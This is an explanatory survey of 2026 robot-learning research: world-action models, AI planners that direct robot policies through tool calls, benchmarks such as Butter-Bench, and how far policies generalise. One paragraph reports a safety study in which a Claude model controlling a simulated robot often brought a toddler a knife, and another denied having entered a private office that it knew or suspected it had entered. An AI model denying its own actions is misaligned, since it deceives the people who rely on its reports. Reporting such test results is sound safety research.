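| Hidden prediction | Starts the computation for future frames but never turns it into pictures | ForeWAM |

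Joint models commonly use flow matching or diffusion to refine the future frames and the movements together, so that the movements fit the predicted video. DreamZero, from early 2026, adapts a large pretrained video generator to do this. According to *MachEmbodied-U0*, it learns from video-only demonstrations, including those performed by a different body. Cosmos Policy, also from 2026, fine-tunes a video model for control and planning. Researchers have not settled on a design, so *OpenWAM* (2026), from Stanford, offers a framework for swapping one way of generating video and movements for another. It won an award at the robotics workshop "Do Robots Need World Models?"

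Praxis-1 is a joint model with 27 billion parameters from Runway, a company known for video generation. Runway announced it in September 2026 and made it freely available in November. Runway's partners have adapted it to a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot. *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in one of these trials, a robot learned to handle planks from thirty minutes of examples and cleared a disordered pile six times out of ten. Thirty minutes is very little data, but four failures in ten would be too many for a warehouse.

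### Does video teach physics that text lacks?

The case for building on video is that it shows how things move and change, which captions mostly leave out. A video of someone pouring milk shows the jug tilting, the stream bending and the level rising, while the caption "a woman pours milk into a glass" contains almost nothing about how milk behaves. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* recalls a slogan that came out of a talk by the company's researcher Jim Fan: "VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models." The post argues that a VLM learns to describe the world but not to predict how it changes, which a robot has to do when a task depends on anticipation.

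There is also far more video than robot data. NVIDIA trained its Cosmos 3 model on 348 million videos and only 8 million samples of actions. If robots can learn mostly from video, their makers would need fewer demonstrations for each new machine. NVIDIA says its research has found that fewer are needed, but NVIDIA and Runway both develop such models, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

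Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) reports one supporting experiment. The company trained one model from scratch on web video and another on video of teleoperated robots, then fine-tuned both to place objects. The model trained on web video missed the target by 16.1 cm on average and the other by 16.0 cm, a difference well within the margin of error. Runway concludes that ordinary video is as good as robot video for the initial stage of training.

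That result is useful, but it doesn't settle whether video teaches something that images and text do not, because both models learned from video. An error of 16 cm is also far too large for grasping a mug. Both models were trained from scratch for the comparison, and Praxis-1 itself is presumably much better, but two methods can easily look equal when neither has learned the task well.

Benchmark scores allow a rougher comparison between the two families. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts on RoboLab-120, NVIDIA's set of 120 simulated tasks, compared with 28.0% for π0.5. It also states that Praxis-1 outperforms every VLA with public parameters. π0.5 dates from April 2025, so some of the gap between the two models comes from a year and a half of progress.

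On the leaderboard kept by NVIDIA, a VLA called BiMind v0.5 is slightly ahead of Praxis-1.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Success rate | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 8 billion | 49.2% | 30 GB |
| Praxis-1 | World-action model | 27 billion | 46.2% | About 70 GB |
| FLUX 3 Action | World-action model | 7 billion | 42.9% | 69 GB |

With 1,200 attempts each, a three-point difference between the top two could be chance. But the VLA is less than a third of the size of Praxis-1, so the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that VLAs are dead. These models also differ in their training data and much else, and nobody should read it as a clean test of video against text. (Systems in which a general AI agent directs the robot scored higher than either, at up to 86.0%.)

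Brooks's objection to learning dexterity from video applies here too, because video does not record force. Video may well teach a robot that milk flows downhill, but it is less clear whether it can teach the parts of physics that are hardest for robots, such as friction in a tight socket.

### Prediction without pictures

If predicting what will happen helps a robot, it may not need to predict complete images. Most of a predicted frame has nothing to do with the task. A video generator has to reproduce the tablecloth's pattern and the arm's shadow, but neither helps the robot work out how to hold the cup.

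Huang and colleagues' model, ForeWAM, takes advantage of this. It adds noise-filled placeholders for future frames to the current image and runs the video network once. Because the network was trained to predict video, its internal calculations for those placeholders already contain some information about what is likely to happen, even though the result is far from a finished picture. A second, smaller network uses this information to produce the movements.

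The team also trained the video network to predict a short code summarising the change between the present and future frames of each recording. Another model had produced these codes by comparing the frames. The aim was to focus the network on changes that come from handling objects rather than on the tablecloth.

They tested each part on LIBERO-Plus, which takes a familiar set of simulated tasks and alters the camera position, lighting, wording and other conditions.

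| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Video prediction in training only | 53.6% |
| With the additional exercise | 54.8% |
| With hidden prediction at run time | 58.5% |
| With both | 76.7% |
| With both, and a movement network of one layer instead of 30 | 77.6% |

Neither part helped much alone, but together they added 23 points. A prediction seems to help little unless it is about the right things, which is close to what the tests of written steps found. When the camera had moved, success rose from 37.0% to 64.6%. The last row is also surprising, because a very small network was enough to turn the video network's prediction into movements.

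Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Actions*, make a similar argument and move further away from predicting video. They argue that a full picture of the future includes changes in appearance and viewpoint that don't matter for control, but omits details that do, such as the moment of contact and the coordination of the fingers. Their policy instead predicts what they call an Effect, a compact code with one entry for each of the next 30 movements. They build this code from recordings, using the movements the person commanded, how the robot's body actually responded, and what changed in the scene.

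A robot's actual movement can differ greatly from the one commanded. If a finger meets a hammer handle, it stops even though the command to close continues, and this difference is a sign of contact. Lin and colleagues adapted π0.5 to predict Effects, which a second network converts into movements. On a benchmark for robots with dexterous hands, the adapted model succeeded in 51% of attempts, compared with 39% for the ordinary π0.5. It led on all five tasks that needed two arms, although some tasks requiring fine control remained difficult.

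Lin and colleagues' method needs future frames only to prepare the training data, and the robot never predicts an image when it operates. Together with Chen and colleagues' policies, which act without writing out their reasoning, this suggests that much of the benefit of working out the next steps comes from practising it during training.

### The cost in time

Anything a robot produces before moving delays the movement. The times below come from different hardware, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

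| System | Intermediate step at run time | Time for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' full chain of thought | Several lines of text | 0.8–1 second |
| The same kind of policy without text | None | Under 0.3 seconds |
| π0.7's world model | Pictures from three cameras | 1.25 seconds |
| π0.7's policy | None of its own | 0.04–0.13 seconds |
| Fast-WAM | None | 0.56 seconds |
| ForeWAM | Hidden prediction | 0.09 seconds |

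ForeWAM is about six times as fast as Fast-WAM even though it looks ahead more. Most of the speedup presumably comes from its small movement network, because that network runs many times for each chunk, while the video network runs only once.

π0.7's pictures are slow even with four H100s, which are expensive data-centre chips, and a number of shortcuts in the calculation. Because the world model draws them in the background while the robot keeps moving, the pictures go out of date. If the world model starts on new ones after four seconds and needs 1.25 seconds to finish, the robot may be aiming for a picture based on a view of the scene that is more than five seconds old. Somebody could have moved the plate by then. The policy still receives live camera images, so it isn't blind to the change, but for a moment its two sources of information disagree.

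This arrangement suits guidance that stays valid for a while, such as which shelf the dish should go on. It cannot help with a slipping glass, which will hit the floor before the new picture is ready.

### The cost of a wrong prediction

Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of attempts without an intermediate step. With a correct one it succeeds in 80%, and with a wrong one in only 10%, because it confidently does the wrong thing. If q is the share of predictions that are correct, its success rate is

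0.8q + 0.1(1 − q)

This is higher than 60% only if q is above about 71%. The numbers are invented, but whether a policy predicts text, pictures or video, the more it relies on its predictions, the more it gains from good ones and the more accurate they have to be.

Developers can reduce the damage by keeping the policy from depending completely on the prediction. π0.7's training leaves out the pictures in most examples, and often other parts of the input, so the policy can work without them. Updating the prediction frequently also helps, because each new one starts from what has actually happened rather than from the previous prediction.

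It is hard to say how often world models make mistakes that matter. Runway tested policies inside its own world model, which generated what the cameras would see after each movement, and found a correlation of 0.95 with results on a real robot. However, Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* explains that the test ranks policies but does not predict their success rates. The test also covers only a single arm working at a table. A world model could overestimate every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points and still rank the policies perfectly. A robot that relied on the same model to decide whether a grasp would hold would be wrong fairly often.

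Contact is the most likely source of such errors. If a plug catches on the rim of a socket, a predicted video of it sliding in is no help to the robot. O'Shei doubts whether models like Praxis-1 will still work when an unexpected contact makes the real scene differ from the predicted one, and thinks only real work on partners' machines can settle the question.

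## Can a general AI agent plan for a robot and direct it?

Written steps, subgoal images and predicted video all help a policy choose its movements. A developer can instead leave the planning to a separate AI agent, a general model that repeatedly takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. For example, the agent plans to open the fridge door first, and the policy moves the arm to open it. These agents already choose sensible steps for many household tasks, but they are less reliable at tracking where the robot is and judging whether a step is finished.

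### SayCan: useful and possible

Before language models could take in images, they contained a lot of knowledge about housework but none about the robot's situation. A model asked how to get crumbs off a table might suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that didn't have one. SayCan, which researchers at Google and its sister company Everyday Robots introduced in 2022, avoided this by making the language model choose from a fixed list of skills the robot had already learned.

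For each skill k, the system calculated

score(k) = P(k | ℓ, h) × P(success | k, o)

The first factor is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's name as the next step, given the instruction ℓ and the list h of steps chosen so far. It measures how useful the skill seems. The second is the probability that the skill would succeed if the robot tried it now, given what the robot senses, o. A separate network, trained on the outcomes of many attempts, estimated this second probability from the camera image. The robot carried out the skill with the highest score, the software added that skill's name to h, and the process repeated until the best option was to stop.

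Suppose somebody asks the robot to deal with crumbs on a table. The robot is standing at the table and the sponge is by the sink. With invented numbers, the choice between three skills might look like this:

| Skill | How useful it seems | Chance of success now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Go to the sink | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| Pick up the plate | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

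The robot needs the sponge for the job, but the sponge is out of reach, so the robot goes to the sink. Once it is there, picking up the sponge might have a usefulness of 0.80 and a 0.85 chance of success. The score would then be 0.68, and the robot would pick up the sponge.

SayCan's language model received only text. If the sponge slipped out of the gripper on the way back, the list of steps taken so far would still include "pick up the sponge", and the model would probably suggest wiping the table next. SayCan was also limited to a fixed list of skills, so the model's knowledge about cleaning couldn't help with a job that needed a skill outside that list.

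### A planner that calls the policy as a tool

Current planners are usually VLMs, and they direct the robot through tool calls. A tool call is a piece of text that names a function and its inputs, such as "run the policy with the instruction 'put the bottle in the blue bin'". Ordinary software reads the text, runs the function and returns the result to the model. The whole loop has five steps:

1. The planner receives the user's request and the current camera images.
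2. It works out what has to happen and chooses the next subtask.
3. It calls a tool. This is often a VLA, but it can also be navigation software or a web search.
4. It examines new images to judge whether the subtask worked.
5. It moves on, tries again or changes the plan.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives the example of a robot that has to sort rubbish into the correct bins for its location. The planner looks up the local recycling rules online, identifies the objects on the table, and matches each one to a bin. The policy then only has to put each object in its assigned bin. A VLA on its own cannot look up the rules.

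Splitting the work also lets each model run at its own speed. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which connected general AI models to robots, a model usually took 5–15 seconds to reply to one or two images, and often 15–60 seconds if it reasoned at length first. That is far too slow to steer a hand, but it can be acceptable between subtasks.

The planner is still limited to what the policy can do, and it has to find the right wording for its instructions. "Tidy the cable" and "pick up the black cable near the plug" may produce quite different movements from the same policy.

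### Gemini Robotics ER 2

Google DeepMind released the embodied reasoning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 on 30 July 2026. According to its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it is based on the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash, with additional training data for embodied reasoning. It accepts text, images, video and audio but outputs only text, so it cannot move a robot itself. Any dexterity comes from the VLA or other software it calls.

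Developers declare each robot function as a tool and stream video and sound to the model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the model called the navigation and arm functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a packet of popcorn. Because the video arrives continuously, the model can plan the next step while the robot carries out the current one, which removes the long pauses that occur when a planner waits for each step to end. Parada reports that the model can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

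A planner that runs for minutes has to know how far the robot has got. ER 2 supplies two kinds of answer:

- *Progress classification* puts a video into one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. The model chose the correct band 57.4% of the time. Guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.
- *Moment finding* gives the time at which something happened, such as a knot becoming tied. The model's accuracy was 91.3%, and its answers were 0.96 seconds away from the correct time on average.

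Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 beat earlier Gemini models and competing general models at progress classification. It came close to much larger models at moment finding and ran four times as fast.

Progress classification is too coarse for a planner to decide when to stop. A light bulb that needs one more turn and a bulb that is fully tight both belong in the top band, and the model picks the wrong band more than 40% of the time. Moment finding is more useful here. Google's developer guide *Video understanding* shows how to ask for the time a task was completed, or an empty answer if it wasn't. A one-second error makes little difference when a robot is tying a bin bag, but it matters when the robot is pouring coffee, one of Google's own examples. At 30 ml a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late would add about 29 ml, roughly a tenth of a large mug.

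Google also tested how well the model directs a robot through tools. In separate tests, the model gave commands to a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in simulation, and a person teleoperating a robot. ER 2 outperformed its predecessor, ER 1.6, in all three. The test with a person is the most informative about planning. A skilled operator can carry out almost any sensible command, so most of the failures must come from the commands themselves.

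One ER 2 system can also direct several robots. In Google's demonstration, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 works with a two-armed Franka machine, and they hand parts of the job to each other. The planner then has to choose which robot does each step, as well as the order of the steps. For example, a wheeled robot suits a smooth indoor floor, while a humanoid may do better on uneven ground.

The planner is also a good place for safety checks because every command passes through it. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when somebody came near and let it resume work only when the area was clear. Google has also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether a planner refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. The model card still forbids using ER 2 for safety-critical work, such as healthcare and transport.

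### World Action Agent: a general model at the controls

ER 2 is a general model with extra training for robots. *World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the VLM unchanged and alters what it receives and how its choices are carried out. The VLM chooses positions for the gripper, and conventional motion-planning software calculates how to reach them. The system has no VLA, and the VLM doesn't write a program for the robot.

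Zhang and colleagues' design addresses three weaknesses of general VLMs. They are good at judging that a gripper should hold a pan by its handle, but poor at giving the handle's position in millimetres. They cannot tell whether the arm can reach a given pose. And even a well-planned movement usually ends slightly off target.

The first is a better view. The software builds a three-dimensional model of the scene and renders two close-up images of the place where the gripper and object will meet, from viewpoints at right angles to each other. A bowl that seems to be directly above a plate in one image may be too far forward, and the second image shows the gap.

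The second is rehearsal. When the VLM proposes a pose, the software draws a translucent robot in that pose on every image and reports whether the arm could get there without a collision. The VLM can revise the proposal as often as necessary before the robot moves. It can also pass the fine adjustment to another agent, which edits the pose in a separate conversation and returns only the result.

The third is correction by dragging. If the bowl is still 2 cm from its target after the arm has moved, the VLM marks a point on the bowl and the place in the image where that point should be. The software uses the camera position for each view to convert this drag into a gripper movement, so the VLM doesn't have to calculate a distance.

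The VLM also needs information about how to do tasks, such as what to check before letting go of an object. The system stores this in a library of written skills with reference pictures. GPT-5.5 wrote the first versions, then revised them using one expert recording for each task in LIBERO-90. The skills describe relations, such as how much clearance the gripper should have, rather than exact positions, which the system works out from the current scene.

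The system succeeded in 75.6% of attempts on LIBERO-Pro, which modifies the LIBERO simulation tasks to expose memorised movements. That was the best result so far, ahead of 72.0% for ASPIRE, which writes and repairs robot programs. The same skills worked in robosuite, a different simulator, without further learning.

However, a VLM has to be strong to work without fine-tuning. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, initially succeeded in only 1.7% of attempts at tasks that were not in the fine-tuning data. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on recordings of the system in use, it succeeded in 43.3%. A good interface can spare developers from training a VLM to move a robot, but this small VLM still had to learn how to use the interface.

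### Coaching a robot through an air fryer

When a robot fails at a long task, it is often unclear whether the plan or the movement caused the failure. Ai and colleagues at Physical Intelligence separated the two by giving the same policy, π0.7, different amounts of help. They asked it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations.

When told just to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. Then a person watched and told it each step: grasp the handle with the left hand, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato with the right hand, put it in, close the air fryer. The robot did far better with the same policy, which could already produce the movements but not the sequence.

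Ai and colleagues then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the spoken steps, as a planner that writes each subtask instruction. They trained it for five tasks: loading an air fryer, emptying one, toasting a bagel, scooping rice into a cooker, and moving food from a microwave to a fridge. On all five, the robot made roughly as much progress with the trained planner as with a live coach. Teaching the tasks this way required someone to talk the robot through them repeatedly, but no new teleoperation.

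This only works if the policy follows instructions well. The company's earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6, made very little progress on the air fryer and bagel tasks even with a coach, so a better planner would not have helped them much.

The experiment doesn't prove that planning was all the robot lacked. A coach who watches the robot also notices when a grasp has failed and repeats the command, and so supplies perception and checking as well as a plan. The air fryer also wasn't entirely new to the model. After a long search, the team found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in a home and some related material in the public DROID data, though these looked quite different from what the robot did in the test.

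The trained planner had also learned from coaching on the same tasks it was tested on, so its results are weak evidence that it could work out how to use a pressure cooker. A general VLM might do better at that, since instructions for pressure cookers are easy to find on the web, but it would also have to phrase them in a way the policy could follow.

### Butter-Bench: a planner without arms

Another way to isolate planning is to give the robot almost nothing physically difficult to do. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real settings, did this in *Butter-Bench*. They connected language models to a small wheeled robot, similar to a robot vacuum cleaner, with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The models could drive, turn, take photographs, consult a map, navigate to a point on it, and exchange messages with people. Their overall job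 was to deliver butter to somebody in an office.

Six models each attempted every task five times. Three people did the same tasks remotely with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the building's layout in advance.

| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages near the door | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
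| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Reach a distant place in moves of at most 4 metres | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score across all the tasks at 40%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 (37%) and GPT-5 (30%). People averaged 95%. The whole delivery was easier than some of its parts because it had no 4-metre limit and the robot could ask up to ten questions.

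The two tasks that involve another person are the most revealing because neither is physically demanding. The robot only had to see that a chair was empty, or stay where it was. The models tended to treat a step as complete after arriving at a place on the map or sending a message, without checking the result. A better policy would not prevent this failure.

The route-planning scores overstate the models' ability. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 60%, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck. The models kept choosing points on a straight line to the target, regardless of walls. After enough failed attempts, the robot sometimes drifted round the corner and came within 4 metres of the kitchen.

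Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the predecessor of ER 1.6 and ER 2, averaged only 27%, so Sharrock and colleagues conclude that training for embodied reasoning did not help. The evidence is weak, because in 30 attempts each, ER 1.5 succeeded 8 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12 times. ER 1.5 may also have started from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, since it responds at about the same speed.

All of these models are more than a year old. In 2026 tests by Berman and colleagues, general models steered a simulated four-legged robot through eleven navigation tasks, such as searching a walled arena, while a pretrained policy moved the legs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100. Newer models were clearly better than Claude Opus 4.1, but they still failed when they had to keep track of the robot's position for long.

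In one of the eleven tasks, the model had no camera. It received a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to write out every movement command before the robot set off. Most models struggled at first but improved after a few practice runs, and Mythos Preview improved after one. On a longer and harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded, even with twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models had learned one particular sequence rather than how to plan a route. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a newer test that guards against such memorisation. A model practises each task five times with a simulated humanoid, keeps only its own notes and code, and then has to do the task in ten scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

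### Project Fetch: programming a robot dog

An agent can also direct a robot by writing the software that controls it. In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude Opus 4.1. The team with Claude completed more of the tasks and took about half as long. Only that team made substantial progress towards having the robot fetch the ball by itself.

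Opus 4.1 could not do the work alone. Like the team without Claude, it got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7 and no team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
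| Time for all five tasks in the comparison | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12.1 minutes |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

The five tasks included connecting to the camera and the laser scanner and detecting the ball. These are programming jobs, which general models are very good at, and the robot's own software handled walking. The result therefore shows how quickly an agent can now get an unfamiliar robot working, but it is much weaker evidence of how well it can direct the robot through physical work.

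Opus 4.7 failed to fetch the ball, which was the part of the task that needed physical control. It had a sound plan and moved the robot behind the ball to push it back to the start. But a beach ball rolls off course, and the robot has to notice this quickly and adjust its next push. People controlling the robot by hand managed it with some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball automatically, so the task was possible with this robot and its sensors.

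### When the agent overrules the policy

Adding a planner can also make a robot perform worse. Berman and colleagues had general models supervise MolmoAct, a VLA, on 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the supervising model could accept, change or replace it. Every supervised system did worse than MolmoAct alone. The newest supervisors reduced performance the least. But Mythos Preview, the strongest model in most of the tests, did worse here than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it replaced too many movements that would have worked.

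The team also devised three tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. On these, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 rightly accepted fewer of its proposals than on the familiar tasks, while older Claude models accepted them at about the same rate as before. Several supervised systems had some successes, but only the one with Mythos Preview completed a significant share of attempts. Each model had only 36 attempts, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

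Berman and colleagues' supervisors had a different job from the VLM planner that Galanti and colleagues added to π0.5, which may explain why only the planner brought large gains. The planner chose the subtasks, while the supervisors interfered with individual movements and mostly worked on short tasks that MolmoAct already knew, where there was little to plan. An agent seems to help most when it chooses the subtask and lets the policy control the movements, unless the policy is clearly failing.

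Longer reasoning had little effect on most of Berman and colleagues' results and sometimes lowered them, although it improved Mythos Preview's navigation.

### Planning, perception or movement?

Individual failures give a better idea of what goes wrong than the averages do.

| What happened | Where | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 announced the butter and drove to its charger six seconds later | Sharrock and colleagues | Planning: no check that the user had taken it |
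| Claude Opus 4.1 turned too far while inspecting the packages, lost sight of them and gave up | Sharrock and colleagues | Perception: lost track of its direction |
| A model drove closer to some stairs to photograph them, and the robot went over the edge | Sharrock and colleagues | Movement: poor control of short distances |
| Grok 4.1 Fast sent a robot dog towards a table that was only a reflection in a glass door | Berman and colleagues | Perception |
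| Claude Opus 4.6 identified a bin, judged that it was out of the way, and walked the robot into it | Berman and colleagues | Perception: misjudged the bin's position |
| No model could take the robot dog once round the office corridors | Berman and colleagues | Perception and memory: missed or misjudged turnings |

In most of these cases the model's plan was reasonable, but it had misread the scene. Experiments with extra information also suggest that perception was the problem. Berman and colleagues gave the models a compass reading, and every model they tested with it navigated better. When the models controlled a robot arm directly, the researchers added a cursor that a model could move over the image to identify an object and get its distance. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Coloured depth maps contained similar information but made almost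 no difference, so the models apparently needed a specific number more than another picture.

A planner that works only from text descriptions is at a disadvantage. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that supplies AI training data. When Astra used text descriptions to choose from a list of ready-made movements, much as SayCan's language model did, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at a simple task. When it used camera images and controlled the movement itself, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder task, at about $5 per attempt.

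Safety training can also fail when a model misreads a scene. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first described in text and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but with the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Some failures had other causes. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use.

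## How far do robots now generalise to new tasks, places and bodies?

An agent that plans well still needs a policy that can carry out each step. Policies can now do familiar chores in unfamiliar homes, transfer some skills from one robot arm to another, and do some short tasks for which nobody deliberately collected training data. Most of the evidence comes from developers' own tests, and outside tests of the same or related models have often produced much lower scores.

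### Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested the model π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. A two-armed robot on wheels received a short command, such as "place the dishes in the sink", and the model chose the steps. The robot attempted each task ten times, and many of the tasks took two to five minutes. The team reports that the robot consistently succeeded at putting dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket.

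The evaluation measured task progress. In the dishes task, the robot gets one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for putting it in the sink. A robot can therefore score 75% by picking up all four dishes but putting only half of them in the sink.

The robot had learned all of these tasks from demonstrations in other homes, so only the rooms, the objects and their arrangement were new. Black and colleagues were not aiming for new skills, according to the company's announcement of the model.

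To measure how much an unfamiliar home matters, the team trained a second version of the model on data that included the test rooms, which for this experiment were mock kitchens and bedrooms. The ordinary model, trained on 104 other locations, did about as well. Being unfamiliar with those rooms therefore made little difference to the robot's performance, and most of its remaining failures must have had other causes. Black and colleagues mention unfamiliar types of drawer handle, cupboards that were physically hard to open, and an arm that hid the spill it was supposed to wipe. The robot also sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

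New objects caused little trouble either. In a separate test, the robot was told which of five objects to move. The team put the right object further away than the others, so a policy that ignored the instruction would choose correctly only about 20% of the time. π0.5 succeeded in 83% of attempts with familiar kinds of object and 94% with kinds missing from its robot data, such as a funnel and safety goggles. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 83% is an average of a drawer test and a sink test, while the 94% comes from a drawer test alone.

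Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 with more varied instructions. They wrote 14 sequences of three to six instructions for four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. The robot had to rearrange objects, operate furniture and clean up spills. π0.7 followed a high share of the instructions, far more than π0.5 or π0.6. But this measure, like task progress, gives credit for unfinished sequences, so the share of whole sequences completed would be lower.

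The π0.7 team also tested whether the robot was following its instructions or repeating a habit. Its training data contained many examples of clearing a table by putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. The team asked it to do the opposite, putting seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. π0.7 did this much better than the earlier models, which tended to follow the usual routine.

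### Familiar chores on a different robot

A skill is harder to transfer to another robot than to another kitchen, because the best way to move depends on the arm. Ai and colleagues tested this with tasks they had recorded only on other robots. The UR5e in the table is an industrial arm, much longer and heavier than the arms on the company's small two-armed robot.

| Task | Robots in the recordings of that task | Robot in the test | Result |
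|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several types | Small two-armed robot | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
| Putting a bag in a backpack, nesting food containers | Two-armed UR5e | Small two-armed robot | π0.6 and π0.7 did well, π0.5 did badly |
| Putting shirts in a grocery bag | Small two-armed robot | One-armed UR5e | π0.7 did far better than the others |
| Folding towels and shirts | Small two-armed robot | Two-armed UR5e | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with subgoal images |

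The UR5e had to move differently from the small robot in the recordings. On the small robot, operators bagged shirts by holding the bag open with one arm and filling it with the other. The UR5e can reach higher, and π0.7 used its single arm to pick up each shirt and put it in the bag. When folding shirts on the small robot, operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 grasped the cloth from directly above, which suits arms that stand at the sides of the table.

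However, the model's training data included UR5e recordings of other tasks, such as those with the backpack and the food containers, so the UR5e was not a new body for it. The model had learned to fold shirts on a different robot, and the test required it to apply that skill to an arm it could already control. All of these robots have two-fingered grippers, so the results are weak evidence about transfer to a human-like hand.

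The team compared π0.7's shirt folding with that of ten people, all in the top 2% of the company's operators by experience. They averaged 375 hours of teleoperation, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each operator made three attempts without practice. An attempt succeeded only if it earned all six points, three for completing the folds and three for neatness. The operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and averaged 90.9% task progress, compared with 80% and 85.6% for π0.7. (Thirty attempts can't give a success rate of 80.6%, so a few may have been repeated or left out.)

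This result is impressive for a robot with no recordings of the task, but the people it was compared with, though skilled, were making their first attempt on this robot. Ai and colleagues describe the UR5e as hard to teleoperate because its arms have a lot of inertia and its grippers are imprecise. The operators would probably have improved with a few hours' practice. The shirt also started flat on the table, so the robot didn't have to untangle it.

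Google DeepMind gives its model a little training on each new robot. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a VLA that runs on the robot's own computer, adapts to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. The company demonstrated this on three robots whose shapes, sensors and joints differed greatly. If each example lasts a minute, 200 would take a little over three hours to record, which a small manufacturer could easily do.

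The announcement gives no success rates, so the number of examples is hard to interpret. ACT, the small single-task method from 2023, needed only about 50 demonstrations to learn one task on one robot. On-Device 2 has little advantage over ACT if the 200 examples teach it three or four tasks. But if they teach it to control the new arms, so that it can do dozens of tasks it learned on other robots, manufacturers could stop collecting a large data set for every machine.

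### Short tasks that nobody set out to record

Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 could also do short tasks, such as pressing a French press plunger and wiping a ruler, without demonstrations of them or further training.

These tests are better evidence of generalisation to new tasks than the home tests, because the goals were new as well as the objects. The movements were probably less new, since a robot that has pushed buttons and closed lids can already press down on something, and one that has wiped counters can wipe a ruler. So the tests mostly show that the model can apply a known movement to an unfamiliar object for a new purpose.

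Across their experiments, Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60–80% for unseen tasks and unseen combinations of task and robot, and often above 90% for tasks in the training data. These tasks were short. For longer ones, such as loading an air fryer, the model needed a person or a trained planner to supply the steps.

### What does "unseen" mean?

In these tests, a task counts as unseen if the company did not deliberately record it. The training data may still contain something similar, because a person recording another task may have done it along the way or given it a different label. π0.7's training data also included public robot recordings, first-person video of people at work, and images and text from the web.

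The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes the air fryer as the company's prime example of combining skills in new ways. The example also shows how hard it is to establish that a task is new, because the team later found two related recordings. One was labelled "push the frying basket into the airfryer" and the other as putting the basket on the counter. Both labels spell "airfryer" as one word, so a simple search for "air fryer" would have missed them.

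A company's own tests can also make a task familiar to a new model, if the training data includes recordings of earlier models attempting it. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on recordings of earlier models at work, including during evaluations, but left out those from tests of generalisation.

The π0.7 team acknowledges that the model may mostly be recombining skills from other situations, but argues that this is what compositional generalisation means. Whether a behaviour is wholly new or combines old ones makes little difference to a user, as long as the robot does what it is asked.

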